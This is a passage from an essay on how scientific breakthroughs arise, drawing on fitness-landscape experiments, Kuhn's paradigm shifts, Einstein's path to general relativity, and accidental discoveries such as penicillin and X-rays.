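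An easy improvement can prevent a better one that needs several changes. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) models a population that can either take one immediately useful mutation or cross a fitness valley to something better. In a small population, the easy mutation mainly limits the time available for crossing, because once it has spread to everyone, the original type is extinct and the population can no longer cross from there. Both small and large populations cross the valley more often than populations of intermediate size.

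### Programs that evolved a complex function

Avida is software in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study EQU, a function that compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they agree. The shortest program they could write for EQU had 19 instructions. Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could only copy itself, and no single mutation in the ancestor could produce even the simplest logic function.

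The researchers gave extra processing time to programs that performed EQU or any of eight simpler logic functions. The simplest functions doubled a program's allowance, and EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned extra time, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

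No particular intermediate function was necessary. The team ran 360 further populations in which one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward, and EQU still evolved in 124 of them, or 34%. The routes also varied widely. The lines of descent that led to EQU took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent, although 16 mutations could in principle have been enough. Any one route was extremely improbable, but there were so many possible routes that EQU evolved in nearly half of the original populations.

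A single mutation completed the EQU function in 19 of the 23 successful populations, and a double mutation did so in the other four. This would be hard to guess from the finished program alone. In one population that the team studied closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of the 111 steps that led to it, 45 improved fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 reduced it. The second-to-last step disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared, so the harmful step had been essential. They found an essential harmful mutation just before EQU appeared in two other populations.

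These populations crossed short valleys, but none crossed the wide one that appeared when the simpler functions were not rewarded. Lenski and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may think they biased the experiment by rewarding useful intermediates, and reply that evolutionary theory requires such intermediates. That is a fair answer about evolution, but it leaves open how often a hard scientific problem comes with simpler problems that are worth solving for their own sake and whose solutions can be reused.

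### Five mutations in 120 orders

Research on a real enzyme shows that steps can depend heavily on one another without creating a valley. The enzyme lets bacteria break down penicillin and related antibiotics, and five particular mutations in it together raise resistance to one of these drugs, cefotaxime, by a factor of tens of thousands. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) built all 32 combinations of the five mutations and measured how much cefotaxime was needed to stop bacteria carrying each combination from growing. Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the 120 possible orders.

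For example, the mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but less stable, while M182T makes it more stable. G238S alone raised the dose from 0.088 to 1.4 micrograms per millilitre, and adding M182T raised it to 32. M182T alone produced no detectable gain, because the original enzyme was already stable enough. Natural selection would therefore favour M182T only after G238S.

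Yet the landscape had a single peak. Every combination except the best had at least one further mutation that raised resistance, so a population that kept improving could not get stuck. In the order that was most likely under the team's simplest model, the dose went from 0.088 to 1.4, then 360, 2,100, 2,900 and finally 4,100. A random order of the five mutations would include a useless or harmful step 85% of the time, but a population guided by resistance at each step would avoid those orders. Its path would also be fairly predictable, since two or four of the orders, depending on the model, accounted for half of the total probability.

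The choice of mutations favours this result, because the researchers started with five they already knew worked well together. They also counted only direct routes, and detours through other mutations could make more orders workable.

### Citrate and a hidden stepping stone

The most closely studied case of a rare innovation comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria live in flasks with a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or about 15 years, a few cells in one population could use citrate, but only weakly. Their descendants got better at it and came to dominate the flask.

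The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so the researchers could restart the population from different points in its past. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) summarizes these replays, in which 270 revived clones yielded 17 new citrate users, all from clones of generation 20,000 or later. In the original ancestor, mutations to citrate use were too rare to measure, at fewer than four per ten trillion cells per generation. This difference suggests that something in the population's history had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

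Blount and colleagues divide the history into three stages. In the first, potentiation, earlier mutations made citrate use possible. In the second, actualization, the bacteria duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. This gave them a very weak ability to use citrate. In the third, refinement, extra copies and other mutations strengthened that ability. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, the duplication and one later mutation are enough for full use of citrate, but apparently only after other mutations had made this two-step path possible. Kliebenstein (2015), in *Evolution retraces its steps to advance*, writes that the population needed two mutations with opposite effects on metabolism. A record of the final form alone could easily omit the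 first one.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) revised this account in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. They inserted a copy of the newly arranged transporter gene into strains from different times and measured its effect on fitness. In the ancestor, it seemed to give an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference the method could detect. In strains from the successful lineage between generations 10,000 and 20,000, it reduced fitness by about 5%. By generation 29,000, it raised fitness again, by about 2.4%. The population's adaptation to glucose had created a fitness valley that was not there at the start, and further mutations then removed it.

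Even at the start, when the first step was slightly useful, other mutations improved growth on glucose much more, and cells carrying them would have driven the first citrate users extinct. Such a small advantage could survive long enough for refinement to begin only after the easy improvements had run out.

Other biologists deny that the innovation needed a special history. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, gave bacteria citrate as their only food, or gave them a little sugar as well and left them with the citrate for a week at a time after the sugar ran out. They isolated 46 mutants that had independently evolved to use citrate. The first mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations, and the ability was refined within 100. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling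 the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, add that Lenski had picked a strain with a broken gene, so it needed an extra mutation to use citrate fully. The broken gene cannot be the whole explanation, since six of the 46 mutants came from the same strain.

Leon and colleagues reply that starving cells gain so much from even a slight ability to use citrate that their earlier history hardly matters. Both sides may be right about their own experiments. Bacteria took 15 years to make the change under one set of conditions and a few weeks under another, largely because the first step gave them a bigger advantage under the second. In research, a more sensitive experiment or an easier test case could similarly increase the benefit of a half-finished idea.

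### Ways round a valley

People can also avoid a valley by dividing a design into units that they can test and keep separately, as Hora did in Simon's story of the watchmakers. With a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, the average number of parts someone must add to complete an unbroken run of n is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

Tempus must add a thousand parts without interruption, so he adds about 2.3 million parts for each watch he finishes. Hora builds each watch in 111 runs of ten pieces (a hundred small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself), which takes fewer than 1,200 additions. Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long, half of Simon's rough estimate. In NK model terms, Hora's method works only if parts depend mainly on others in their own unit. The Wrights had this advantage when they tested wings in a wind tunnel, separately from the engine and controls.

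Recombination helps when different individuals already have the separate changes. Suppose 1% of a sexually reproducing population carries A and another 1% carries B. If mating is random and the two genes pass to offspring independently, about one newborn in 20,000 has both. If a carrier of one had to acquire the other by mutation, about one in 50 million would. Sex can also separate a successful pair again. *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) finds that a low rate of recombination can shorten the crossing time by several orders of magnitude, while a high rate lengthens it. A scientist who brings a finished method into a new field similarly combines things that were developed separately, which may be partly why Shi and Evans found so many highly cited papers by outsiders.

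Wright's own solution, described by Crow (1994) in *Sewall Wright*, was a large population divided into many partly separate groups, which he thought gave evolution its best opportunities. Different combinations of genes can arise in each group, and successful ones then spread to the rest. Chance can make a slightly harmful gene common in a small group, but hardly ever in a large one. Crow calls the theory popular and influential but still controversial.

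Neutral changes provide another route to such advances. Nearly half of the steps to EQU in the closely studied Avida population had no effect on fitness when they occurred, but they altered what later mutations could do. Similarly, in the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton rewrote Newton's mechanics in a form that gave the same predictions, and in the 1920s physicists used that form to build quantum mechanics. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* points out that a mutation with a small enough effect also behaves as a neutral one in a small population.

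A searcher can also accept some losses. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* mentions occasional downhill moves and long jumps to a random distant point as ways to reach higher peaks. A long jump is unlikely to succeed because it amounts to a fresh guess. Downhill moves work better when the valley is shallow, but the searcher needs a reason to keep going. Even Einstein abandoned nearly correct equations for gravity before he returned to them in 1915. A stepwise quantilizer that scored each move by its immediate improvement would also seldom move downhill.

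In *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) proposed a search method that ignores progress toward the goal. Their *novelty search* rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tested it by evolving controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for a conventional search that rewarded them for finishing close to the exit.

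The maze suits novelty search because a robot that keeps reaching new places in an enclosed space must eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, letting robots wander off indefinitely, novelty search nearly always failed. A search for new drugs would face a similar problem, because there are far more possible molecules than places in a maze, and almost none of them cure a disease. For most research problems, a search for novelty would also need some way to judge which new things are interesting.

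### Whether inventions resemble the model

The management scholars Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson tested Kauffman's model on about 17,000 American patents granted in May and June 1990 (*Technology as a complex adaptive system*, 2001). They treated the technical subclasses that the patent office assigned to each invention as its parts, and used earlier patents to estimate how strongly those parts depended on one another. A subclass that had appeared in a hundred patents with eighty different subclasses was evidently easy to combine, while one that had appeared in a hundred patents with only five others probably depended on being combined with the right ones.

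Patents with moderately interdependent parts received the most citations, and those with highly interdependent parts received fewer. This is roughly what the model predicts. Some interaction between parts makes better designs possible, but too much leaves people stuck on poor local peaks.

The evidence is indirect. A subclass may have few partners because nobody was interested in trying others. Citations are as imperfect a measure for patents as for papers, and the data leave out inventors who got stuck and gave up.

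Unlike a blind climber, inventors can have a theory of why their designs work. In a second study of patents, *Science as a map in technological search* (2004), Fleming and Sorenson found that drawing on scientific research helped most when an invention's parts were highly interdependent. They suggest that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations and gives them a reason to continue when early results are bad. An inventor with a sound theory can judge an incomplete combination by what the theory predicts for the whole, even while the prototype works less well than the machine it is meant to replace.

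## Conceptual change and paradigm shifts

An inventor with a sound theory can succeed after a run of bad prototypes, but sometimes the theory itself has to change. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that such changes happen differently from ordinary research. In what he called normal science, researchers share a *paradigm*, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, supplies puzzles and the tools for solving them. Some puzzles, called anomalies, resist every attempt at a solution. If scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with these anomalies, the field enters a crisis, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over.

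Kuhn held that the paradigms before and after a shift are *incommensurable*, meaning that the terms of one cannot fully express the concepts of the other. A comment reproduced in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) gives the word "planet" as an example. For Ptolemy, a planet was something that orbits the Earth, so the Sun was a planet. For Copernicus, planets orbit a star, so the Earth was a planet and the Sun was not. A theory's definitions depend on each other and on its laws, so nobody can change one without changing the rest.

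### The argument from inexpressible concepts

Kuhn's account raises a serious objection to the idea that breakthroughs consist of ordinary steps. He thought normal research succeeds because scientists pick problems they can solve with techniques close to those they already have, and a base distribution that imitates those scientists would favor the same problems. If every ordinary step leads from one statement that existing concepts can express to another, then even a thousand such steps can't reach a theory that needs new concepts. Reaching it would require a step to which the base distribution gives almost no probability.

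Kuhn wrote that a new paradigm, or a sufficient hint of it, emerges "all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night", and that how this happens may remain permanently inscrutable. He said the people who come up with new paradigms are almost always very young or new to the field, though he admitted that nobody had studied this systematically.

The argument is valid, so the main question is whether ordinary steps stay inside S. Scientists borrow mathematics, extend analogies and coin provisional terms, and they can define new words using old ones. Kuhn later limited incommensurability to small groups of terms that people have to learn together. He also noticed that a revolution for one group may be routine for another. For example, astronomers could accept X-rays as a simple addition to knowledge, but physicists who worked on cathode rays could not.

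### Einstein's search for the equations of gravity

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is perhaps the best example of a breakthrough made by a leap, and many of his working notes survive. In 1907 he was writing a review of special relativity, his 1905 theory, in which the laws of physics are the same for all observers who move at constant velocity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes the job as checking that each branch of physics fitted the new theory. Einstein also asked whether the laws could be the same for accelerating observers. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. Someone in a closed, accelerating room would therefore see objects fall exactly as they do under gravity. Einstein called this equivalence the most fortunate thought of his life.

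By 1911 Einstein had realized that astronomers should be able to detect gravity bending starlight. After he moved to Zurich in August 1912, he decided that gravity was a matter of geometry, and that the *metric*, which gives the interval between neighbouring points of space and time, should replace Newton's gravitational potential. *Research Notes*, by the editors of his papers, traces this to an analogy with Gauss's theory of curved surfaces. Einstein did not know the mathematics he needed, so he asked Marcel Grossmann, an old classmate who had become a professor of mathematics. Grossmann searched the literature and found that Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita had already developed it.

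The historian John Norton studied Einstein's notebook from these months page by page. Einstein starts with beginner's questions, such as whether a simple quantity stays the same when the coordinates change (it doesn't). He also rederives a result of classical mechanics, that a body sliding freely on a curved surface follows the shortest path. In general relativity, a falling body follows the analogous path through curved spacetime. Einstein's calculation on this page therefore connects classical mechanics with general relativity, and most physicists of the time could have followed it.

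Einstein then looked for an equation linking curvature to matter. With Riemann's mathematics he obtained a candidate which, for weak gravity, becomes

□h_μν = −2κT_μν

Here h_μν measures how far spacetime departs from flatness, T_μν describes matter and energy, κ is a constant, and □ measures how h_μν varies over space and time. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, explains the trouble with it. Once Einstein added the conservation of energy and his choice of coordinates, the equation forced matter to have the same density everywhere, so it could not describe a star. He repaired it by subtracting a term:

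□(h_μν − ½η_μν h) = −2κT_μν

where η_μν is the flat metric and h is the sum of the diagonal entries of h_μν (its trace). This is the correct equation of general relativity for weak gravity. The full version, R_μν − ½g_μν R = κT_μν, has the same kind of subtraction, and Einstein published it three years later.

Einstein gave up the repaired equation because it made space slightly curved in a weak, unchanging field. He was sure that space stays flat in such a field and that only one of the metric's ten components varies. This assumption was wrong, as he had warned in an earlier paper that it might be, and the curvature does no harm because it hardly affects slow-moving bodies. On the next page of the notebook he tried another equation derived from Riemann's mathematics, but soon rejected it too. Historians still disagree about why he rejected the second equation. The majority view, which Janssen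 and Renn (2015) defend in *Arch and scaffold*, is that he mistook a convenient choice of coordinates for part of the physics.

In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published different equations, which Einstein had built largely by analogy with electromagnetism. This *Entwurf* ("draft") theory explained only about 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions. Einstein still became more confident in it, and even argued that equations valid in all coordinates were impossible. In the autumn of 1915 he discovered that the theory could not handle rotation and that his proof that it was unique was invalid.

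Einstein solved the problem with a surprisingly modest change. He kept the framework he had built around the draft theory but redefined the gravitational field as a sum of three terms instead of one. The framework then produced the second equation he had rejected in the notebook. He published it on 4 November, corrected it twice in three weeks, and had the final theory on 25 November. He later maintained that mathematical principle alone had led him there, which Janssen and Renn call highly misleading. They think the draft theory served as a scaffold, though they concede that nobody can tell whether the new definition came before or after his return to Riemann.

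Einstein wrote down nearly the right equations within months of learning the mathematics, but took three years to recognize them. His difficulty during those years was that he had no reliable way to judge his progress, so a correct answer looked like a failure.

The earlier steps are less well documented. Straumann knows of almost no surviving notes from Einstein's first attempts at a theory of gravity. In the notebook, the metric appears suddenly at the top of a page, after 13 pages on electrodynamics and heat. This step looks the most like a leap, and the record becomes detailed just after it.

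Zahavy argues that the step to general relativity was a jump that neither data nor deduction could supply. Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet. This lack of a crisis also fits poorly with Kuhn's account, in which a crisis usually precedes a paradigm shift. But Einstein did have some data, because all bodies were known to fall at the same rate, and Newton's theory left this as an unexplained coincidence. Zahavy also accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions. If so, the jump was limited to choosing those assumptions rather than producing the whole theory.

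### Planck's quantum

Kuhn's later research makes another famous revolution look more gradual. Textbooks date quantum theory to 14 December 1900, when Max Planck supposedly announced that energy comes in packets. Planck was studying how the light inside a heated cavity depends on temperature. The accepted formula had failed at low frequencies. He had found a better one by interpolating between it and the new measurements, and he wanted to derive it. According to Nauenberg (2016), he was apparently unaware of the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the absurd classical prediction that many textbooks give as his motive.

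For this, Planck borrowed a method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who had divided energy into equal packets to count the ways molecules can share it. Two molecules can share three packets in four ways (3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, 0 and 3). Boltzmann could let the size of the packets shrink to zero, but Planck had to fix it at hν, the frequency ν times a new constant h, because an established law of radiation required it.

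Kuhn argued in a 1978 book that Planck saw this as a way of counting and went on believing that the energy of each oscillator varied continuously. Potters, in *Opening up HPS-debates*, quotes Kuhn as saying that the idea of restricted energy "played no role" in Planck's thought until after his 1906 lectures. Darrigol's essay in Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues (2000), *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity*, sorts historians into those who think Planck introduced discrete energies, those who think he left the matter open, and those who side with Kuhn. The best argument against Kuhn is that a faithful use of Boltzmann's method would have given Planck a different, incorrect formula, so something in the derivation was new, whether or not Planck saw it. Late in life, Planck wrote that the constant h had meant a more radical break than he first suspected.

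Whichever reading is right, Planck took a known method and held one quantity fixed. Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest showed in 1906 that Planck's formula required discrete energies. Staley (2016), in *On Reading Kuhn's Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity, 1894–1912*, drew from Kuhn's book the lesson that physicists with different training reinterpreted Planck's work, sometimes radically. Several people therefore developed the new concept over several years, each starting from existing work.

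Some critics object that Kuhn's history of the quantum contains neither the crisis nor the sudden switch that his general theory predicts. Potters replies that a paradigm can be a worked example that scientists extend to new problems, as Planck extended Boltzmann's counting method. This defence of Kuhn is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from inexpressible concepts, because it means the old paradigm supplies some of the steps toward its replacement.

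### Darwin's notebooks and Maxwell's models

Charles Darwin recalled in his autobiography that he read Thomas Malthus on population in 1838 and at last had a theory to work with. The psychologist Howard Gruber, in *Darwin on Man* (1974), compared this memory with the notebooks Darwin had kept since July 1837. In Darwin's first theory, simple living particles arise spontaneously and the species descended from them have a limited lifespan. He dropped this theory but kept the picture of species as branches of a tree. He had also written about variation, inheritance and the great fertility of some organisms before he read Malthus. His entry of 28 September 1838 describes population pressure forcing better-adapted forms into the gaps in nature, but the next day he wrote at length about the sexual curiosity of monkeys and apes, which suggests that he did not experience the reading as a revelation.

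The entry still added something new, because Darwin used the death of most offspring to explain how species change. Naturalists already knew that most offspring die, but they mostly thought this kept species as they are. Alfred Russel Wallace also remembered Malthus when he reached the same theory twenty years later, so at least one other prepared naturalist could take the step.

James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism is a more direct test of Kuhn's objection, because Maxwell started from mechanics and arrived at a concept, the electromagnetic field, that Newtonian mechanics cannot express. Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, reconstructed his route in *Creating Scientific Concepts* (2008). Maxwell imagined space filled with tiny spinning vortices, whose rotation would account for magnetic forces. Neighbouring vortices that spin the same way would rub against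 each other, so he put rolling particles between them, like the idle wheels in a machine, and found that a flow of these particles behaved like an electric current. To include static electricity, he made the vortices elastic. Elastic materials carry waves, and the speed he calculated for these waves was within about 2% of the measured speed of light. In 1865 he republished the equations without the vortices and wheels.

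According to Nersessian, each model had to satisfy constraints from both mechanics and electrical experiments, and the combination eventually obeyed laws that fitted no ordinary mechanical system. Published papers are usually poor evidence of how someone thought, but Maxwell published the first two parts of this work in 1861, before he had developed the elastic model, so he did not impose their order afterwards.

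### Sudden insight in the laboratory

People do report that ideas come to them in an instant. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) gave people problems to solve and asked them every 15 seconds how "warm" (close to the answer) they felt. The ratings tended to rise gradually on algebra problems, but rose much less before the solution on insight problems, where the answer seemed to come without warning. One insight problem asked when water lilies that double in area every day, and cover a lake in 60 days, would cover half of it. (The answer is day 59.)

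If that is typical of discovery, searchers have no sign of progress when they need one. But the ratings measure only what people feel. In experiments by Kenneth Bowers and colleagues (1990), people who could not find a word linking three others could still tell, more often than chance, which sets of words had such a link, so some progress evidently happens before people notice it.

Stellan Ohlsson proposed in 1992 that people get stuck on a problem because the way they have represented it doesn't bring the right knowledge to mind. They get unstuck by adding information, redescribing part of the problem, or dropping a restriction they had assumed. Ohlsson, Günther Knoblich and colleagues tested this in 1999 with false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which people had to correct by moving one stick. Changing IV = III + III into VI = III + III is easy. Correcting III = III + III also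 takes one move, turning the plus sign into an equals sign, but it is much harder because few people think of changing an operator.

Other psychologists explain such difficulties by ordinary search. In the nine-dot problem, people have to join a square of nine dots with four connected straight lines, which is possible only if the lines run outside the square. James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle (2001) modelled people as choosing each line to cover as many dots as possible, and trying something different only when the remaining lines could not cover the remaining dots. In the model, the first lines cover so many dots that people discover too late that they will run out of lines. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba had found in 1981 that telling people to go outside the square helped only a minority to solve the problem, so a mental block against leaving the square cannot be the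 whole difficulty.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon (1990) treated the change of representation as a search too. They asked people whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners are the same colour. People took longest to see this on a blank grid and were quickest when the squares were labelled "bread" and "butter" alternately. The surprisal of a new representation therefore depends partly on the cues available. These puzzles take minutes or hours and have known answers, which limits the comparison with scientific breakthroughs.

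### The evidence needed to find a hypothesis

When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted his theory, he said he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends him in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) with an argument about information. Picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that only one wrong hypothesis in a million would pass provides about 20 bits, which still leaves about a hundred wrong candidates. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to single out a hypothesis, and comparatively little to confirm it. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first thought of them, and probably much more than enough.

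Several readers objected that Einstein could have been lucky. Most confident theorists are wrong, and people remember the one who was right. Einstein's record supports the objection. In 1914 he had much the same evidence and was increasingly confident in the draft theory, which was false. By 1919 he also had the correct result for Mercury, which was a better reason for confidence than having thought of the equations.

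The notebook also suggests that Einstein did not need all the evidence at once. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein set for the theory, including agreement with Newton for weak gravity. If the requirements were independent and each ruled out 15 of every 16 candidates, together they would supply 28 bits of information, enough to reduce 268 million candidates to about one. A searcher can apply such requirements one at a time over years, without making a single 28-bit guess. But one mistaken requirement can eliminate the right answer, as Einstein's belief in flat space did.

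### Where the leap goes

Kuhn was largely right that these new theories did not fit the concepts their creators started with. But these scientists did not have to jump straight from the old concepts to the new ones, because they borrowed from elsewhere: Grossmann's geometry, Boltzmann's counting, Malthus on population, the idle wheels of machinery. Few physicists in 1912 would have thought of Riemann's curvature on their own, but asking a mathematician for help was an ordinary step.

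Einstein's choice of problem and representation is harder to break into unsurprising steps. Several physicists wanted a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, including Gunnar Nordström, whose theory kept spacetime flat, but trying to build one on accelerated motion was much rarer. Planck reportedly advised Einstein against the project because he would not succeed, and nobody would believe him if he did. We can't say how improbable Einstein's choices were, because his notebooks begin too late and nobody has collected the notebooks of physicists who pursued equally strange analogies without success.

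Making even a moderately improbable choice of this kind risks years of work, because the test comes so late. Einstein adopted the metric in 1912 and got the right answer for Mercury only in November 1915. At that pace, one person could test no more than a handful of such choices in a career.

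## Accidental discoveries and the recognition of anomalies

Einstein set out to find a theory of gravity, but other discoveries began with an accident, such as mould growing on a plate of bacteria. Such a discovery can be very improbable even though nobody took an unusual step, because much of the improbability lies in the accident itself.

### Choices and responses

In research, choices alternate with results. An investigator does something (a₁), the world responds with a result (o₁), the investigator chooses again in the light of it (a₂), and so on. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole path is the product of all these terms, which we can sort into two groups:

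P(path) = [π(a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁, o₁) × …] × [W(o₁ | a₁) × W(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) × …]

Here π is the investigator's policy and W is the probability of each response from the world. The surprisal of the path is therefore the surprisal of the choices plus the surprisal of the responses. The following invented figures describe a bacteriologist who finds a useful mould by accident.

| Event | Decided by | Probability |
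|---|---|---|
| Grows a plate of bacteria | Investigator | 1 in 2 |
| Leaves it on the bench, not in the incubator | Investigator | 1 in 4 |
| A rare mould that kills bacteria lands and grows first | World | 1 in 100,000 |
| Looks at the plate again before washing it | Investigator | 1 in 2 |
| Grows the mould separately | Investigator | 1 in 5 |
| Tests it on other bacteria | Investigator | 1 in 2 |

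The path has a probability of one in 16 million, or about 24 bits of surprisal. The mould accounts for 16.6 bits and the five choices together account for 7.3, with no single choice exceeding 2.3.

A limit on how far a policy may depart from a base distribution applies only to the choices. The W terms are the same for any two investigators who make the same choices, so they cancel when we compare how likely each was to follow the path. A machine that perfectly imitated this bacteriologist would have the same chance of encountering the same accidents.

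A large field gives a rare event many chances to happen. If bacteriologists leave a million plates on benches each year, the mould lands on about ten of them, and at the odds in the table someone looks, isolates it and tests it about once every two years. If only one bacteriologist in a thousand would grow the mould, the average wait rises to 400 years. The mould's arrival is the least likely step for any one person, but when the field makes the discovery can depend on how likely bacteriologists are to grow it.

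### Penicillin

By the usual account, Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to St Mary's Hospital in London in September 1928 and found mould on a plate of staphylococci, bacteria that often infect wounds. The bacterial colonies around the mould had turned transparent.

Later bacteriologists could not repeat this. As Blake explains in *The Penicillin Myth* (2025), penicillin attacks bacteria while they are building their cell walls, so it hardly affects colonies that have finished growing. In 1970 Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department, proposed that the mould landed at about the time Fleming spread the bacteria, that Fleming did not incubate the plate, and that cold weather then held the bacteria back while the mould grew. Hare could reproduce the plate if he kept it below 20 °C for four or five days. Weather records showed that a heatwave ended on 28 July 1928 and that the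 temperature passed 20 °C on only two of the next nine days. Fleming's contribution to the product was leaving the plate out, while the spore and the weather were the world's.

Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist, proposed a less remarkable account in 1989. Fleming's first notebook entry on the mould, dated 30 October, records a planned experiment in which he grew the mould first and added bacteria afterwards. Fleming had already discovered lysozyme, an antibacterial substance in tears and egg white, and his team had looked for it in snail slime, vegetables and the tears of zoo animals. Root-Bernstein suggests that Fleming's test of the mould was another routine check for lysozyme, and that he was surprised when the mould stopped bacteria that lysozyme doesn't affect.

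Blake prefers Root-Bernstein's version because Hare's requires several coincidences. These coincidences count against Hare's version less than they seem to, because bacteriologists had prepared enormous numbers of plates and we are discussing this one only because it led to a discovery. The two-month gap in the notebook is better evidence for Root-Bernstein's version.

Noticing that a mould can stop bacteria was not rare. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming said that an observant bacteriologist saw one microbe inhibit another nearly every week, and that this familiarity had probably delayed the study of antibiotics. *Early descriptions of antibiosis* (Foster and Raoult, 1974) describes two much earlier observers. William Roberts, a Manchester physician, reported in 1874 that bacteria hardly grew in liquid where a *Penicillium* mould was flourishing. In October 1875 the physicist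 John Tyndall exposed a hundred tubes of hay, turnip and beef broth to the air, and found that wherever the mould formed a thick layer, the bacteria died or became dormant. Neither man tried to make a medicine from the mould. Emmerich and Loew in 1899, and later Gratia and Dath, did try to use one microbe against another, but had little success, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for 1945.

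People who reported moulds inhibiting bacteria before Fleming may not have seen penicillin. Nineteenth-century writers called all the green *Penicillium* moulds by one name, so nobody can now identify the species. Atlas of Science's *Is that penicillin or penicilline* warns against treating every report of a mould inhibiting bacteria as an earlier discovery of penicillin. Fleming tested several other moulds and found that they did not make it.

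Fleming went further than Roberts or Tyndall by showing that the crude mould fluid still stopped staphylococci when diluted a thousand times, and that it harmed neither white blood cells nor the animals he injected. Every earlier antiseptic he had tested did more damage to the white cells than to the bacteria. Hare, by contrast, recalled that he and his colleagues glanced at the plate and forgot about it.

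But Fleming could not concentrate penicillin, and work on it largely stalled for a decade. Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, cured a few eye infections with crude penicillin in 1930 and 1931 but never published the results. *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* describes a settled belief at the time that chemicals were too toxic to use inside the body. Fleming thought the success of the sulphonamide drugs in the 1930s had changed doctors' minds before Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified penicillin at Oxford. Hare's cold spell may have been improbable, but the lack of follow-up work delayed the drug, and that work became much more likely once the sulphonamides had shown that such a drug was possible.

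### X-rays and the cosmic microwave background

The discovery of X-rays did not require an unlikely event. Physicists had been passing electricity through nearly empty glass tubes for decades, and such tubes emit X-rays whenever the voltage is high enough. According to *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016), Wilhelm Röntgen was preparing to repeat and vary William Crookes's experiments with these tubes. In November 1895 he saw a fluorescent screen glowing some distance away, even though he had covered the tube in black card. He investigated for about seven weeks before publishing.

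Others had encountered the effects of X-rays before Röntgen. Crookes reportedly returned fogged photographic plates to the manufacturer as defective. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings in Philadelphia accidentally made an X-ray picture of two coins, could not explain it, and filed it away until they read of Röntgen's work six years later. X-rays were commonly produced and people had noticed their traces, but Röntgen was unusual in treating such traces as something to explain.

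The cosmic microwave background is an even clearer case. This faint radiation, left over from the hot early universe, constantly reaches the Earth from every direction, so any antenna that is sensitive enough will pick it up. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were preparing an antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey for radio astronomy, and measured noise equivalent to about 3.5 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) that they could not explain. The noise remained after they pointed the antenna at New York, checked its joints, evicted a pair of pigeons and cleaned up the droppings.

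Edward Ohm had measured about 3 kelvin of excess noise with the same antenna in 1961, but the figure fell within his margin of error. Andrew McKellar had calculated in 1941 that molecules between the stars were at about 2.3 kelvin, but nobody recognized what was warming them. Penzias and Wilson had a better reference source to compare the sky with, and they needed to know the antenna's own noise exactly for their planned measurements, so it was a fairly ordinary choice for them to keep investigating the noise.

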